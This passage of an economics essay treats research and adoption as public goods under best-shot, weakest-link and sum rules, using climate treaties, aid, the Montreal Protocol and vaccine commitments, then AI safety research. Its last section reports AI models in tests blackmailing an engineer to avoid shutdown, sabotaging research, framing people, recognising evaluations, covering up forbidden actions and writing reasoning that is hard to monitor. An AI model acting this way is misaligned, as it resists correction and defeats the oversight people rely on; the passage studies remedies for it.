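In the two-stage game a single producer can make the discovery for everyone, but here a single country would lose money by trying. The research needed to bring the adoption cost down to 1 costs 225. The country would receive 20 and pay 1 to adopt, which leaves only 19 to cover the research. At least twelve countries would have to share the research bill to break even.

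Hoel and de Zeeuw's good equilibrium depends on the assumption that the research of separate programmes adds up. If only the largest programme counted, as under the best-shot rule, twenty separate programmes of 11.25 would leave the adoption cost at 20 instead of 1. The additive assumption may fit climate technology better than the best-shot rule does. Barrett (2009), in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, argues that one government cannot avert dangerous climate change by deploying one new technology, although people who invoke the Manhattan Project sometimes hope it could.

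The benefits of adoption also add up. The coalition of 16 is worth 16 to each outsider, whereas under the weakest-link rule four refusals would make it worthless. But the weakest-link rule would give countries a much stronger reason to adopt. Each would receive its 20 only if all 20 countries adopted, so a country that trusted the others to adopt would be willing to pay up to 20 to do the same. Research would not have to bring the adoption cost anywhere near 1. Three countries could then fund the research alone and still gain, though two would lose money. The three would spend 26 in total, which would bring the adoption cost to 8.66 and leave each of them 2.68 ahead.

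Hoel and de Zeeuw also assume that all countries are alike, so their model leaves out a country that is especially reluctant to adopt. Suppose one country's adoption cost were always twice the others'. It would adopt unprompted only once research reached 450 units, or 22.5 per country, which is more than the 19 that each gains. With additive benefits, the other nineteen could fund 225 units of research and adopt without it, for a net benefit of about 6.2 each. Under the weakest-link rule, they would gain nothing by adopting without it.

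### Adoption that spreads or stalls

In Barrett's exception, the cost of adoption falls because other countries adopt. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, write out the payoffs. If m of the n countries have already adopted, the next one pays

c × (n − m)/n

Suppose c is 3 and there are 20 countries, with each adoption worth 1 to every country. (This example omits the full model's ordinary ways of cutting emissions.) The first adopter pays 3 and the last pays 0.15. After 13 countries have adopted, the next would pay 1.05, slightly more than it gains from its own adoption. After 14, it would pay 0.90, so it adopts, and so do the rest. Universal adoption and no adoption are both equilibria, and a treaty needs only to bring adoption to the tipping point of 14 countries.

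Narita and Wagner give the example of an international convention on pollution from ships, which set equipment standards for oil tankers. The more ports complied with the standards, the more a tanker owner gained by installing the equipment. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2012) argues more broadly that climate negotiations have a "tipping set", a group of countries whose switch would induce all the others to follow.

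Knowing where the tipping point is may not be enough, because adoption takes time. In the simplest version of Narita and Wagner's model, some countries can adopt at once and others only later. The early countries gain only if the later ones follow, which the later ones have no reason to do unless the early ones have already adopted. The early countries must therefore decide whether to adopt by guessing what the later ones will do.

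A longer version lets every country choose when to switch. Switching costs more when many countries do it at once, because the firms that supply and install the equipment have limited capacity. The starting share of adopters may alone determine the outcome, with adoption spreading to all countries if the share is above the tipping point and dying out if it is below. In other cases, the same starting share can lead to either result, depending on what countries expect. If they think the technology will spread, they adopt it and it does, but if they think it will fail, even those that have adopted it may abandon it.

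Expectations can decide the outcome in this way when

δ² < 4c/σ

Here δ is the rate at which countries discount the future, c is again the cost to a lone adopter, and σ measures how steeply switching costs rise with the speed of the change. Patient countries that can switch cheaply are the most exposed, because more of their gain depends on what others will do later. A high c also increases exposure, because it makes each country's cost depend more on the number of adopters.

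Narita and Wagner suggest that long-term goals, such as the Paris Agreement's 2°C limit on global warming, can help by giving countries a shared expectation of full adoption. This is plausible, but Carlsson and colleagues' weakest-link groups mostly failed when they were unsure how much to give. Unlike a deadline for all new ships to meet a certain standard, a temperature limit doesn't specify how much each country must do or when.

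### Sharing research with members and outsiders

In the models discussed so far, research is available to everyone. A treaty could instead reward its members by giving them better access to the results. El-Sayed and Rubio studied an agreement whose members pool their research and choose their spending jointly, while outsiders learn only part of what the members find. Each country then chooses its emissions independently. At most six countries join, however many there are, and the number falls to three as more of the research reaches outsiders. Members invest more than outsiders, and a country that leaves saves more on research than it loses from the increase in emissions.

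If the agreement requires members only to share information and lets each decide how much to spend, every country joins, but the agreement achieves only a small part of what full cooperation could. Countries are willing to join because sharing existing results costs them little. They stay out when members must also promise to pay for more research.

Rubio (2016), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, found a case in which every country joins the treaty and the gains are large. In this model, enough research can eliminate a country's emissions completely. Full membership is stable if emissions are harmful enough and outsiders learn little of the members' research. Suppose 20 members share the work equally. A country that leaves and learns only a fifth of what the others find must do roughly four-fifths of the work itself, rather than a twentieth,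 to get clean technology. If emissions do enough damage, even a country that leaves and settles for a dirtier technology invests more than it did as a member.

Keeping research from outsiders can thus attract members, but it also makes adoption more expensive for any country that stays out. According to an LSE policy summary of research on this trade-off, 40% fewer countries are expected to sign the agreement if members share clean-energy innovations with outsiders, but the innovations later draw outsiders towards clean technology. Under the weakest-link rule, withholding research is useful only as a threat that brings every country in, because the members need any country that stays out to have the technology.

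Members may also be able to do the research and leave outsiders to adopt the result. Rubio reports that Hoel and de Zeeuw found an equilibrium of this kind in a 2014 paper that models countries as different from one another. A small treaty can then lead to wide adoption if the research makes the technology cheap enough.

In later work, Jaakkola and van der Ploeg's *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology* models a breakthrough that becomes more likely as countries invest more. When research results spill over borders, countries free-ride on each other's research as well as on each other's emission cuts. Gersbach and Riekhof (2017), in *Technology Treaties and Climate Change*, propose linking the two problems through a market in emission permits, using revenue from permit auctions to top up what innovators earn from licences. They find that,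 under plausible conditions, this would lead to more innovation and lower emissions than permit trading alone.

Cheaper adoption can weaken a country's bargaining position if countries negotiate after doing the research. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. Harstad explains that countries that foresee this will invest less beforehand, so short-term agreements can leave them worse off than no agreement. This problem doesn't arise in Hoel and de Zeeuw's model because the coalition forms before anyone pays for research.

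The evidence for these claims is mostly theoretical. El-Sayed and Rubio describe the applied studies as inconclusive, because some find that adding technology to a climate agreement increases participation, while others find little improvement. Harstad counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, which is too few to test the models.

### Aiming research at the cost of adoption

The models support research to make a technique cheaper to adopt as well as more powerful. In the two-stage game, a producer's expected gain from adopting is πB − c. When π is 0.66, lowering c by 1 is worth 1 to the producer, while raising B by 1 is worth only 0.66. The less the producers trust one another, the greater the advantage of cutting costs over improving the technique.

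The effect of research also depends on whose adoption cost it reduces. In the five-producer example, one producer's adoption cost of 12 stopped the other four from paying for a discovery. If further research could bring that cost just below 10, a lone discoverer would spend up to 2 more on it. Lowering the other four producers' costs from 2 to 1 would not persuade the fifth to adopt.

The main obstacle to adoption may lie outside the technique. Barrett's 2009 article describes wind power as a proven technology that needs more than better turbines to grow. It cites estimates that wind farms near Chicago could compete with natural gas at a carbon price of $38 per ton of carbon dioxide. Building more of them farther from the city required a price of $76, partly because of transmission costs, and storing their energy as hydrogen required about $93. These figures are old, but they show why research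 on power lines and storage could do more for adoption than research on turbines. Barrett also describes a 100-megawatt nuclear reactor design, a tenth of the usual minimum size, which would suit countries whose grids are too small for a standard plant.

*Beyond Force* (2023), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues that attempts to force the adoption of clean energy through subsidies and regulation will fail, and that the only realistic course is to develop clean technologies that match dirty ones in price and performance. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's example, this would mean spending 225 on research, for a net benefit of 7.75 per country. The coalition of 16 spent only 60 and achieved an average net benefit of 10, because its members had committed to adopt a technology that was still too expensive for any of them to choose alone.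 Funding research all the way to parity is better when promises can't be enforced, or when a single refusal would ruin the result and the last country won't sign.

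## Paying for discovery and for the reluctant adopter: what rich actors can do

Research can lower the cost of adoption for every producer, but if only one producer finds a technique too expensive, it may be simpler to pay that producer to adopt it. This requires an actor that is rich enough to pay and has enough to gain. The supply of a best-shot good, such as discovery, depends on what the largest contributor can afford, while the supply of a weakest-link good, such as adoption by every producer, depends on what the smallest can afford.

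### How inequality affects each stage

Suppose again that two people have incomes of 4 and 12 and a utility of x × G. Under the best-shot rule the richer person gives 6. Under the weakest-link rule both give 2, because that is the most the poorer person wants to give. If the richer person hands over part of their income, G changes as follows:

| Incomes | Best-shot, if the richer person pays | Weakest-link, in the best equilibrium |
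|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 and 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 and 8 | 4 | 4 |

Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, prove that this holds generally for two countries with the same preferences, as long as the giver remains richer. They conclude that a rich country acting purely in its own interest should do vaccine research itself and publish the results, but may gain by giving poorer countries money for immunisation. They caution that the research may not deal with poor countries' diseases and that those countries may be unable to use the results.

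Inequality can help discovery enough that two people with equal incomes may want to create it. In the best-shot example from Cornes and Hartley with two incomes of 8, the contributor gives 4 to the public good and has a utility of 16, while the free-rider has 32. If the person who expects to contribute instead gives 4 to the other person, incomes become 4 and 12, and only the recipient contributes. The giver's utility rises to 24 and the recipient's to 36.

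The giver has 4 left to spend in both cases, but G is now 6 instead of 4 because the recipient adds 2 of their own. The recipient has no reason to refuse, since 36 is more than they would have got by free-riding. With these preferences, any gift between about 3.3 and 5.7 leaves both people better off than the outcome the giver expected. If a discovery has a fixed price F, a gift can't make the discovery larger, but it can still determine who pays for it.

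### When the rich gain by raising the weakest link

The economist Simon Vicary argued in 1990 that rich contributors may have selfish reasons to pay to raise the lowest contribution. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes his remark that such gifts can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". The paper also solves a game in which two countries first make gifts and then contribute to a weakest-link good.

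Their solution applies to the incomes of 4 and 12. The poorer person spends half of any gift on private goods, so a gift of t raises G from 2 to (4 + t)/2. The richer person must match this level as well as pay for the gift, and so has a utility of

(12 − t − (4 + t)/2) × (4 + t)/2 = 20 + 2t − 0.75t²

This is highest when t is 1.33. G then rises from 2 to 2.67, the richer person's utility from 20 to 21.3, and the poorer person's from 4 to 7.1.

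Each unit the richer person gives costs them 1.5 units of private spending and raises G by only 0.5, so with these preferences they give nothing unless their income is more than twice the other person's. With incomes of 6 and 10, G stays at 3, although the richer person would like it to be 5.

Once the ratio is above two to one, the best gift always leaves the poorer person with a third of the combined income. If the total is 16, G falls from 4 to 2.67 as the ratio rises from one to two. Further inequality does not lower it further, but only if the rich person gives.

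### Money or the good itself

A rich islander could also build part of a poor neighbour's dyke instead of sending money. Vicary and Sandler (2002) compared the two kinds of gift in *Weakest-link public goods*. With incomes of 4 and 12, the choice makes no difference. If the richer person supplies 1.33 units of the good, the poorer one cuts their own contribution from 2 to 1.33, and G is again 2.67.

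The choice matters when the recipient is so poor that they have little to cut. With incomes of 2 and 14, the best gift of each kind has these results:

| Gift | G | Richer person's utility | Poorer person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Money (3.33) | 2.67 | 21.3 | 7.1 |
| The good itself (3.5) | 3.5 | 24.5 | 7 |

In the last row, the poorer person stops contributing, and each further unit from the richer person then raises the lowest level by a full unit. The richer person does much better by giving the good than by giving money, while the poorer person would slightly prefer the money. The richer person switches between the two when the poorer person has about 18% of their combined income.

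These figures assume that both people can produce the good at the same cost. Caparrós and Finus point out in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology* that the case for giving money rather than the good is stronger if the recipient can produce it more cheaply. They also note that gifts of the good effectively turn the weakest-link rule into a sum, since one party can make up another's shortfall.

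Lei and colleagues tested both kinds of gift with students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each pair had 10 units to divide between private spending and the public good. The researchers chose the payoffs so that, in theory, G would be 3 whichever kind of gift players could make. In the last 20 rounds it averaged:

| Incomes | Gifts of money | Gifts of the good |
|---|---|---|
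| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

Giving money worked better in the more equal pairs, while giving the good itself worked better in the less equal ones. Lei and colleagues found that very poor players who received money spent too much of it on themselves. In theory, these players had to pass on 3 of the 4.75 units they held after the gift, whereas those who received the good had to do nothing more. Rich players who could choose preferred to give the good in both kinds of pair, although this was not always best for them.

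Unlike donors in the experiment, real donors can attach conditions to their gifts, but Jayaraman and Kanbur warn that conditions need penalties the donor is willing to impose. Under the weakest-link rule, a donor that withdraws support also lowers its own protection, so the recipient may not believe the threat.

A rich actor may also find it cheaper to protect only itself than to protect everyone. On Brooks's square island, a rich owner is better off enclosing only their own half if the other owner will pay nothing.

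### Paying for the technique and the reluctant producer

In the five-producer game, one producer with an adoption cost of 12 prevented the discovery. That producer loses 2 if everyone adopts, so a subsidy of 3 would give it a net gain of 1. The research cost, F, is 6, so the research and the subsidy together cost 9.

A willing producer with a benefit of 10 has only 8 left after paying its own adoption cost of 2, so it won't spend 9. Even the smallest useful subsidy, just over 2, would use up its whole gain. The result changes if several producers share the bill or if one has more to gain:

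| Who pays the 9 | Net gain to each payer |
|---|---|
| One producer with a benefit of 10 | −1 |
| Two such producers, equally | 3.5 |
| All four willing producers, equally | 5.75 |
| One producer with a benefit of 20 | 9 |

The subsidy itself costs the group nothing, because it only moves money from one producer to another. It also helps producers that neither pay nor receive it. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find the same effect when costs are private information. If even one player becomes likely to have lower costs, everyone benefits.

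A subsidy of 3 is enough only if the reluctant producer trusts the others to adopt. If it receives the subsidy only after full adoption, it must spend 12 for a chance of getting 13, so its assurance π must be at least 0.92. At a π of 0.66, the subsidy would have to be at least 8.3. Letting the reluctant producer decide last is cheaper, because a subsidy of 3 is enough once it has seen the other four adopt, and the others can expect it to follow.

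### Payers that wait for one another

Payers can free-ride on one another, as producers can. Suppose two of the producers each have a benefit of 20. Each would gain 9 by paying the whole bill, but 18 if the other paid it. If they decide at the same time and each pays with the same probability, that probability is one half, so there is a one-in-four chance that neither pays. If the two producers instead have benefits of 10, neither can expect the other to pay the whole bill, so each must trust the other to pay half.

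Caparrós and Finus study treaties whose members jointly choose their contributions to a weakest-link good. If all parties are alike, they need no treaty, because the best equilibrium without one is already best for the group. If they differ, no stable treaty raises contributions unless members can pay one another, but with suitable payments there is always one that does.

That treaty may leave out most of the potential payers, as a new example in their framework shows. Each of five producers has a cost of g²/2 for contributing g. Four of them receive a benefit of 4G and the fifth receives G. The fifth prefers a level of 1, so without a treaty everyone contributes 1, and each of the four gains 3.5 net. The best level for the group is 3.4. A treaty must compensate the fifth producer for contributing more than it wants to. Any of the four that stay outside the treaty will still match its level,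 because they would like an even higher one.

| Payers in the treaty with the fifth producer | G | Most that each payer can keep | Gain to a payer that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.75 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 6.88 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 6.88 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 7.72 |

With two or more payers, each does better by leaving and letting the rest compensate the fifth producer. Only the treaty with a single payer lasts, and it leaves G well below the best level. All four would stay if one departure ended the payments, but that would require the remaining three to abandon a treaty that still benefited them. Caparrós and Finus also find that the kinds of inequality that make treaties stable also leave little to gain from them.

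### False claims, hostile producers and broken promises

An offer to subsidise adoption gives willing producers a reason to claim that they are reluctant. Suppose a producer with a benefit of 20 is ready to pay for the research and for a subsidy of 3 to one reluctant producer. If the three other willing producers also demand 3 each, the subsidies cost 12 instead of 3. With the research and the payer's own adoption cost, the total reaches 20, and the payer has no reason to go ahead. Each of the three would then lose a gain of 8 by trying to get 3 more. The payer can reduce the problem by checking each producer's costs, or by offering equipment or engineers that are useful only to a producer that really has trouble adopting.

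Subsidies can also create new costs. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that these credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to keep producing both the refrigerant and the gas.

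Money also can't persuade every producer to adopt. The four willing producers, each with a benefit of 10, together gain 32 from full adoption, or 26 after paying for the research. They can't afford to compensate a producer that loses more than that. A producer that wants the technique to fail may take the subsidy and adopt in name only. Others refuse for reasons unrelated to cost, like the leaders in Kano who believed the polio vaccine was dangerous.

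A producer that has agreed to a subsidy of 3 may also demand more once the others have spent F, because the most the four would pay to secure the benefit then rises from 26 to 32. The payers can cheat too, by withholding the subsidy once the reluctant producer has made a change it can't undo. Paying in instalments as adoption proceeds limits what either side can gain by breaking its word.

Parties can sometimes leave the division of the gains until later without doing harm. In an experiment by Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, groups coordinated better when they bargained over their joint earnings. Bargaining can encourage effort because low contributors risk a smaller share, but it can also discourage effort by making everyone's return uncertain. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a discoverer, which must spend F before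 it knows its share.

### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of rich countries paying others to adopt a technology. It limited the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes, so the main difficulty was adoption. China and India, where CFC use was still low but growing, would not join unless richer countries helped with the cost.

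In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The United States resembled the producer with a benefit of 20, but had far more to gain. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion if it alone cut its CFCs, and about $3.6 trillion if other countries followed the protocol too. The difference of about $2.2 trillion is roughly nine thousand times the fund's first budget. Yet the US government at first opposed the fund, partly because it feared setting a precedent for other treaties.

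Rich countries limited free-riding by dividing the bill according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. To limit exaggerated claims, the fund paid only for extra costs its committee approved. Poorer countries had ended almost all their reported use of CFCs by the 2010 deadline, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

The fund wasn't the only incentive to join, because the protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The ozone layer also isn't a strict weakest-link good, since each country's cuts help even if another refuses. The case shows that payment can bring in reluctant parties when the payers have a lot to gain, but not how much the money contributed.

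It also shows why payers need to keep checking. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The illegal production was missing from official reports. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown on illegal producers.

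### Advance market commitments

A single payment can also reward both discovery and adoption. Economists distinguish "push" funding, which covers costs whether or not a project succeeds, from "pull" funding, which pays for results. A foundation that pays the five producers' whole research cost of 6 is using push funding, and it gets nothing if one producer refuses to adopt.

Suppose the foundation instead promises the discoverer slightly more than 1 if all five producers adopt. If the discoverer is certain that the three willing producers will adopt, it can afford the research, its own adoption and a subsidy of 3 for the reluctant producer. These cost 11 in total, and the discoverer receives its benefit of 10 plus the foundation's payment. The foundation spends far less than 6, and nothing if adoption fails. At a π of 0.66, though, it would have to promise about 5.2, because the discoverer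 now bears the risk that adoption fails.

Vaccines for poor countries need this kind of help. Arce and Sandler explain that drug companies have little interest in a malaria cure because the people who need it can pay very little. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a future vaccine for each dose that poor countries use. Michael Kremer helped develop the idea, and in 2005 a working group he co-chaired gave the example of paying $15 per person for the first 200 million people to receive a malaria vaccine, or $3 billion in total.

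Donors first tried the idea on pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme began in 2009. Companies agreed to supply vaccines for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and donors topped up what companies received for early doses to about $7. The World Bank took on the risk that a donor might not pay, which made the promise more credible to companies.

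In a 2020 review, Kremer and two co-authors reported that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that use in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is encouraging evidence that the commitment sped up adoption, though the rotavirus vaccine differed in other ways too.

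The evidence about discovery is much weaker. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and the first two vaccines in the scheme were nearly finished when it began. Donors never made the malaria commitment. In 2021, the World Health Organization recommended a malaria vaccine for wide use for the first time. GSK had developed it with the help of direct grants, so push funding can also lead to a discovery.

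Covid vaccines show that even rich buyers can pay far less than a discovery is worth. *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) compares prices of $6 to $40 per course with an estimated social value of about $6,200 for the capacity to make one course a year. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates. According to a model described in the paper, it should have spent more than three times as much, on 27 candidates.

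A fixed price per dose also does not reward speed. In an example that Athey and colleagues cite, a company earns the same $40 billion whether it supplies a billion courses of vaccine in a month or in a year, but it needs twelve times the manufacturing capacity to do it in a month. They recommend combining push funding for factories with a bonus for delivering approved vaccines early.

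## Does one safety breakthrough serve every AI developer?

A rich actor that pays for a discovery helps everyone only if everyone can use the result. The two-stage model assumes they can, but in AI safety that depends on which part we consider.

Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety among three aggregation rules. They classify fundamental advances in areas such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions) as "single best-shot". Basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI are "weakest link", since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Shared standards for assessing safety fall under "aggregate effort", which corresponds to the sum rule. Many countries must help write and apply these standards, or developers may move to wherever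 the rules are lightest.

Blomquist and colleagues present these as separate approaches for policymakers to select and combine. They want breakthroughs to reach every country, but they don't put the rules in sequence, so they don't ask how an expected refusal to adopt a breakthrough would affect the search for it. In the two-stage model, a robustness technique falls under the best-shot rule while researchers are looking for it, then under the weakest-link rule if every developer must use it.

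One safety discovery is enough for every AI developer only if the discoverer publishes it and it works on other developers' models without secret know-how or scarce computing power.

### A technique that spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has met these conditions well. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method together in June 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and video games. In January 2022 OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for outside programmers. Anthropic published its own work with the method that April, DeepMind used it in a chatbot called Sparrow in September, and Meta used it in Llama 2 in July 2023. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown,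 who co-wrote the 2017 paper, took some of the know-how with them when they co-founded Anthropic.

RLHF spread partly because it was commercially valuable. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with it to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. A developer therefore had good reason to adopt RLHF even if it cared nothing about safety. The spread of RLHF strongly suggests that rivals can use one another's methods, but it is weak evidence that they would quickly copy a method that only made their models safer.

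RLHF also stopped being sufficient once models could act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and other companies' models did similar things. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 to its training. Nearly all the training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was RLHF on ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots.

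### From the tests to new situations

Anthropic first tried to correct this by training on cases like those the model had failed. Kutasov and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often each copy chose to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

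| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

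The conversations in the last row differ greatly from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as a set of test-like cases 28 times as large, and the copy trained on them did best on a broader audit of misconduct. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right carries over to new situations better than only showing it the right action.

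A producer can also mistake a good test score for a discovery. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had used the newer methods. If a producer published a technique because of such scores, the other four might each incur the adoption cost c and get very little of the benefit B.

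By December 2026 there was more reason for doubt. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some training carries over much better than other training. But those experiments used older models and a limited set of tests, so the assessment is probably the better guide to what developers can expect now.

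A safety technique can also become less effective as models change. Developers look for misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore giving more attention to methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Producers may have to pay the discovery cost F again whenever models change enough, as doctors need a new malaria drug once parasites resist the old one.

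### From one developer to another

Developers publish a lot of their safety research, though not always immediately. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It published them in May 2026, so other developers did not have the details for more than five months.

AI developers do read their rivals' safety research. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic research as an influence. That research had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did perfectly on Anthropic's misconduct tests because it could tell when it was being tested. A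 year later, Lindsey announced a similar turn towards practical work at Anthropic.

Showing that a method works on a rival's model is harder. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other developers can use their techniques but warn that other models may respond differently. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Some of the training's effect also seemed to depend on the name Claude, since the model misbehaved more often when a test gave the AI another name. A rival would at least have to write documents and stories about its own model.

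Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values if the earlier documents differed, so a rival that copied only the examples might get a different result. But Li and colleagues released their code and, according to a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *Teaching Claude Why*, altered versions of open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The approach can therefore change the behaviour of models from other developers, at least in small demonstrations.

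Outsiders can't run such checks on closed models. The start-up Goodfire published evidence that the individual units inside a model are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) later regretted that nobody could tell whether the methods apply to models with secret designs, but thought it reasonable to expect that at least some of the methods do.

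A discoverer may be unsure whether its technique will work on other producers' models, as well as whether they will adopt it. Suppose the technique works on each of the other four producers' models with an independent probability of 0.9. The chance that it works on all four is 0.66. If each producer then adopts a working technique with probability 0.9, the discoverer's assurance π is (0.9 × 0.9)⁴, or 0.43. That is well below the 0.8 that a lone discoverer needs in the standard example, where the discovery cost is 6. The true figure may be higher, because the leading developers train broadly similar models, and a method that works on three of them will probably work on the fourth.

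### Computing power and know-how

Computing power looks like a minor obstacle for methods that developers apply after a model's main training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search the literature, propose a remedy and test it by training a model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Their best methods reduced all ten, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

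Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure. If their results hold up, F will fall sharply for such problems. The costly discoveries will then be in areas where it is hard to tell whether a remedy has worked, which is also where mistaken claims of success are most likely.

Other methods are harder to adopt late. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter takes little compute to run, but developers must apply it before training starts, so a developer with a finished model would have to train a new one.

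Small details of a training method can matter more than computing power. To produce its advice conversations, Anthropic had Claude write a dilemma and a reply, then rewrite the reply to fit the constitution as closely as possible. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A rival that knew the general idea but not this step would have barely improved on the original 22%. Anthropic has since published the step.

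### One breakthrough or many small advances?

Perhaps no single discovery will make AI safe. If safety comes from many small advances, the sum rule may describe the research better than the best-shot rule. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, found that their documents, advice conversations and more varied training exercises each helped, and that the improvements added to one another. They also expect that fully aligning a frontier model will take further methods, such as ensuring that training never rewards bad behaviour.

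Whether advances add up depends on how much they overlap. Suppose three techniques, each used alone, would leave 50%, 30% and 10% of dangerous failures uncorrected. If they all correct the same failures, using all three still leaves 10%, and only the best technique counts. If they work independently, the share left is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015

or 1.5%. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, to which every technique contributes. Yet the best technique alone prevents 90% of the failures, and the other two together prevent only another 8.5%. Measured by failures prevented, safety research is then a better-shot good.

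Even if many advances are necessary, nobody has to make the same advance twice. Let vⱼ be the safety that technique j adds, and let dᵢⱼ be 1 if producer i pays to discover technique j and 0 if it doesn't. If the techniques don't overlap, research produces

G = v₁ × max(d₁₁, …, dₙ₁) + v₂ × max(d₁₂, …, dₙ₂) + …

The best-shot rule therefore still applies to each technique, and the sum rule applies across techniques. This reply preserves the two-stage model for each technique, but a developer can no longer expect to get the whole benefit by paying F once.

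The cost of many small discoveries is also easier to share fairly than the cost of one large one. Suppose, ignoring adoption costs, that a single technique costs 6 to discover and is worth 10 to each of the five producers. The discoverer gains 4 and the others gain 10 each. If there are instead ten techniques that each cost 0.6 and are worth 1 to each producer, and every producer discovers two, each gains 8.8. The group's total gain is 44 in both cases. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, players left all the work to one person much less often when they could share it, so goodwill may help more here than in a pure best-shot game. The producers would still need to agree on who works on which technique.

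The right rule may depend on how hard the remaining problems are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The essay reproduces a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which the possible difficulty of AI safety ranges from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Many people improved the steam engine bit by bit, which fits the sum rule, whereas one correct proof would settle P versus NP for everybody. Progress since 2022 looks more like the steam engine, but small improvements may not be enough for much more capable models.

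### Who pays for the research?

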